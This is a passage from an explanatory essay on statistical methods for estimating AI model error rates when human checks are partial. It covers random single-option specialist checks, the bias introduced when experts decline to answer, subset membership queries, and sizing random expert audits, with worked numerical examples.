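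A developer could instead ask further specialists about the same question until one says yes or only one option remains. This takes an average of 2.25 checks per question with four options and 8.4 with 16, so 1,000 checks would yield 444 or 119 ordinary labels, respectively. With four options, one check per question is the better use of specialists' time only if the model is more than 70% accurate. With 16 options and a weak model, one check per question is clearly worse.

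### Tests on questions with known answers

Yin and colleagues first tested the estimator on standard multiple-choice benchmarks, using small OpenAI models. They compared estimates from 300 ordinary labels with estimates from 300 complementary labels (120 of each for GPQA, a small set of graduate-level science questions). The table shows averages over three runs, with the estimated standard deviation of a single run after the ± sign.

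| Benchmark | Options | Accuracy on all questions | Ordinary labels | Complementary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 10 | 78.0% | 78.3 ± 2.4 | 77.0 ± 8.0 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 4 | 92.7% | 92.9 ± 1.5 | 92.7 ± 2.7 |
| GPQA | 4 | 59.5% | 64.2 ± 4.4 | 59.2 ± 9.4 |
| MATH-MC | 5 | 44.2% | 47.6 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 7.7 |
| MATH-MC, step-by-step reasoning | 5 | 83.9% | 84.9 ± 2.1 | 80.4 ± 5.0 |

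The complementary estimates are consistent with the full-set accuracy, but they are much noisier than the ordinary ones.

Two further tests imitated specialists. In the first, a model sorted 496 Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. The reported standard deviations match a split of 31 yeses and 465 noes, which is what the protocol would produce. The standard deviation was 16.5 points with the noes alone and 7.1 with the yeses alone, and combining them lowered it only to 6.5. With 3,269 reports, the combined standard deviation was 2.6 points. The second test used abstracts of medical papers grouped by type of disease, because Yin and colleagues knew of no public medical benchmark whose classes match medical specialties. The model's accuracy on this test was about 70%, and adding the noes to the yeses cut the standard deviation from 0.96 to 0.73 points.

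Yin and colleagues also used complementary labels to guide ADAS and AFlow, two programs that search automatically for better AI workflows. On GPQA, MATH-MC and the medical abstracts, the workflows these programs found beat hand-designed ones. For each program, they tried two scores, the raw share of questions on which a workflow avoided the rejected option and the accuracy estimate calculated from that share, and reported whichever worked better. With ADAS, the raw share worked better on GPQA (47.2% against 42.4%), and the accuracy estimate worked better on the medical abstracts (67.8% against 61.6%).

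Yin and colleagues attribute these gaps to the extra noise in the accuracy estimate. But the conversion multiplies real differences and noise by the same factor, so both scores rank workflows identically on the same labels. The gaps must come from chance or from how the search programs respond to the size of a score. The effect of chance could be large, because the GPQA search used only 88 questions, which gives the accuracy estimate a standard error of about 12 points.

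In all of these experiments, software generated the complementary labels from known answers, so the results confirm the algebra and the cost formula but don't show how specialists would behave when answering questions under the protocol.

### When specialists decline to answer

The main objection to the protocol is that it randomises which question the specialist is asked but not whether she answers it. If she can decline, her refusals can reintroduce selection.

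Experts decline hard questions more often. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged five models' answers to 3,800 questions and could abstain when they lacked the expertise. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of the answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of the answers to the hardest. The models also did worse on hard questions, and the best one's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 47.3%.

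Refusals at these rates would do little harm if they depended only on how hard the question was. In an equal mix of the easiest and hardest questions, the best model's error rate would be 38.4%, and ignoring the abstentions would lower the estimate to 37.5%. However, the physicians could see a reference answer, which overseers of a superhuman system would not have.

Refusals do more damage when they depend on the option. *UrduMMLU* (2026), an Urdu-language benchmark, instructed annotators to mark a question "unsure" if two or more options still seemed equally plausible after checking. This keeps guesses out of an answer key but concentrates refusals on questions with plausible wrong answers.

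Suppose a developer runs the protocol on 4,000 four-option questions, each with one plausible distractor and two blatant ones. Specialists give a verdict 40% of the time on the plausible distractor and 95% of the time on the blatant ones. The model answers 30% of the questions wrong, and in 80% of those cases it chooses the plausible distractor.

| Option drawn | Draws | Rejections | Rejections that hit the model's answer |
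|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible distractor | 1,000 | 400 | 96 |
| Either blatant distractor | 2,000 | 1,900 | 57 |

The specialists reject the model's answer in 153 of 2,300 cases, or 6.65%. Multiplying by three gives an estimated error rate of 20% instead of 30%, so ρ is about 0.67. The random draw did not remove the bias, but it did reduce it, since an overseer who always volunteered a blatant error would have a ρ of 0.3 here.

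A developer who logs the refusals can put bounds on the error rate. The draw picks each option a quarter of the time, so she knows it picked the right one about 1,000 times. Suppose specialists confirmed 800 of those, and the model had given the confirmed answer on 560 and a different answer on 240. The other 200 right options must be among the refusals. The model's error rate is 24% if it was right on all 200 of those questions and 44% if it was wrong on all of them. This range includes the true rate of 30% but not the misleading 20%. The calculation assumes that the verdicts specialists give are correct, but it doesn't depend on why they refuse.

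Most of the narrowing in the range of possible error rates comes from specialists confirming that an option is right. If they had confirmed all 1,000 right options, the developer would know the error rate exactly, apart from sampling error. If they could rule options out but never confirmed one, the range would be 15% to 85%.

Requiring an answer would replace refusals with guesses, and even a few mistaken rejections can badly inflate the estimate. Automated judges rarely refuse, but they may still be guessing. Of the nine language models Philipp and colleagues tested as judges, seven abstained on at most about 0.5% of answers, and two of the strongest never abstained.

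### Asking about the model's own answer

The developer could instead ask the relevant specialist about the option the model chose. Each verdict then shows directly whether the model was right, so one check is worth one ordinary label, compared with 0.44 of a label for a random check in the four-option example.

These verdicts apply only to the answers checked, so each new model needs new verdicts, whereas random checks can be reused for any model. With four options and 70% accuracy, checking the models' own answers requires fewer verdicts for one or two models, and random checking requires fewer for three or more. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, random checking requires fewer only when there are more than 13 models. Models that give the same answer can share a verdict, which raises these thresholds. An automated search that scores hundreds of workflows would still generate too many new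 answers for specialists to check.

Refusals are a problem here too, because in the example above specialists would give a verdict on only 51% of the model's errors. If they confirmed every right answer, a developer who excluded the refusals would estimate an error rate of 18%, and one who recorded them could tell that it was between 15% and 30%. Specialists may also defer to the answer if they know that an AI chose it, as the radiologists did in the mammogram experiment. Random checks avoid this deference because the specialist can't tell whether the model chose the option she is asked about.

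### Asking about several options at once

Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries*, extend the random check to a random set of m options. The annotator says whether the right answer is in the set. They prove that a classifier's average loss equals

m × (average loss over the set, when the answer is yes) − (m−1) × (average loss over the set, when the answer is no).

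"Average loss over the set" means treating each option in the set as correct in turn and averaging the losses. With m = 1, this is the one-option check, and the formula uses only the yeses. With m = 2 and four options, the model's error rate is

1 − a + b/2,

where a is how often the model's answer is in the set when the annotator says yes, and b is how often it is there when she says no. For a model that is 70% accurate, a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, which gives the correct 30%.

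Asking whether the correct answer is in a set of several options can give more information per reply than checking one option. With four options, asking about two leaves two candidates whether the reply is yes or no. Used efficiently, 1,000 such replies are worth about 583 ordinary labels at 70% accuracy, compared with 444 for one-option checks. With 16 options, sets of eight and 20% accuracy, they are worth about 186 labels, compared with 76 for one-option checks.

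This gain depends on one person being able to judge the whole set. A random pair might contain heart attack and ringworm, and neither the cardiologist nor the dermatologist could confidently rule out both. Subset queries therefore work better with annotators who know a little about every option than with narrow specialists.

Su and colleagues tested their method on image collections, with a computer answering the queries from the true labels. Without modification, their formula can produce a negative average loss on limited data, which disrupts training. On photographs of house numbers, with sets of seven out of ten digits, the unmodified formula reached 40% accuracy with one common loss. Replacing negative values with their absolute values raised that to 89%. They leave mistaken answers and uneven queries to future work, and their model doesn't account for refusals to answer.

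### Auditing a random sample to estimate ρ

A company that keeps using volunteered feedback can estimate ρ by comparing that feedback with a random expert audit, as described earlier.

*Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (Zhang, Huang and Jin, 2026) shows how a continuing audit can work. An AI model labels cells in images of human tissue, and pathologists review a random 10% of each batch. The system uses their labels to adjust how confident the model must be for its other labels to skip review. In tests, cumulative errors stayed below the 10% target while up to 70% of cells skipped expert review. The error guarantee depends on the random draw and holds even if the cells or the model change over time.

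The precision of ρ depends mainly on how many errors the audit finds. If there is enough volunteered feedback for its own sampling error to be negligible, the 95% margin on ρ, as a share of its value, is approximately

1.96 × √((1 − E)/(nE)),

where E is the true error rate and n is the number of reviewed items.

| True error rate | Items for a margin of ±50% | Items for a margin of ±20% |
|---|---|---|
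| 30% | 40 | 220 |
| 10% | 140 | 860 |
| 3% | 500 | 3,100 |
| 1% | 1,500 | 9,500 |

A margin of ±20% would place a ρ of 0.5 between roughly 0.4 and 0.6, which seems precise enough to be useful. Reaching that margin takes about 100 errors, so the audit has to include more questions as models improve. If the company asks specialists to check one option at a time, fully reviewing 860 four-option questions would take about 1,900 checks.

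Typical audits are smaller than this. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) used at least 200 expert labels because the corrections it tested became unstable below that number. A sample of 200 is enough for a ±20% margin only if about a third of the outputs are wrong. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 randomly chosen outputs labelled by humans, which would include one or two errors at a 10% error rate.

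Oversampling the outputs most likely to be wrong can reduce the number of items an audit needs. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) recommends this for checking AI-labelled job postings, where a random sample of 250 would contain only about 18 of the missed cases that determine the precision of its results. Suppose an automated judge flags 10% of a chatbot's replies, and these contain 60% of its errors. If the company gives the flagged replies a fifth of the reviews and reweights the results, the audit needs about 530 items instead of 860 at a 10% error rate. The company must still review many unflagged replies, because any errors that both the judge and the users miss will be among them.

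An audit large enough to estimate ρ also gives the error rate directly, so the company needs ρ only to interpret feedback between audits. Both figures are reliable only if the reviewers judge the answers correctly. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which studies partial human audits of multiple-choice benchmarks, simulated its audits on questions with known answers and didn't fully model human mistakes. If reviewers overlook the same subtle errors as users, the audited error rate will be too low and ρ will look closer to 1 than it is.

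Using several reviewers helps with refusals. Philipp and colleagues assigned at least two physicians to every question and added another when the first two didn't settle it, which left only 2% of answers without a verdict. On harder material, even a thorough review leaves many questions unresolved. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used experts and AI models to check the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. They classified 689 as uncertain, some of them because the team attempted repairs only in fields where answers can be checked reliably. If an audit of a model's answers left the same 28% unresolved, the possible error rates would span 28 percentage points, and reviewing more questions would not narrow that range.
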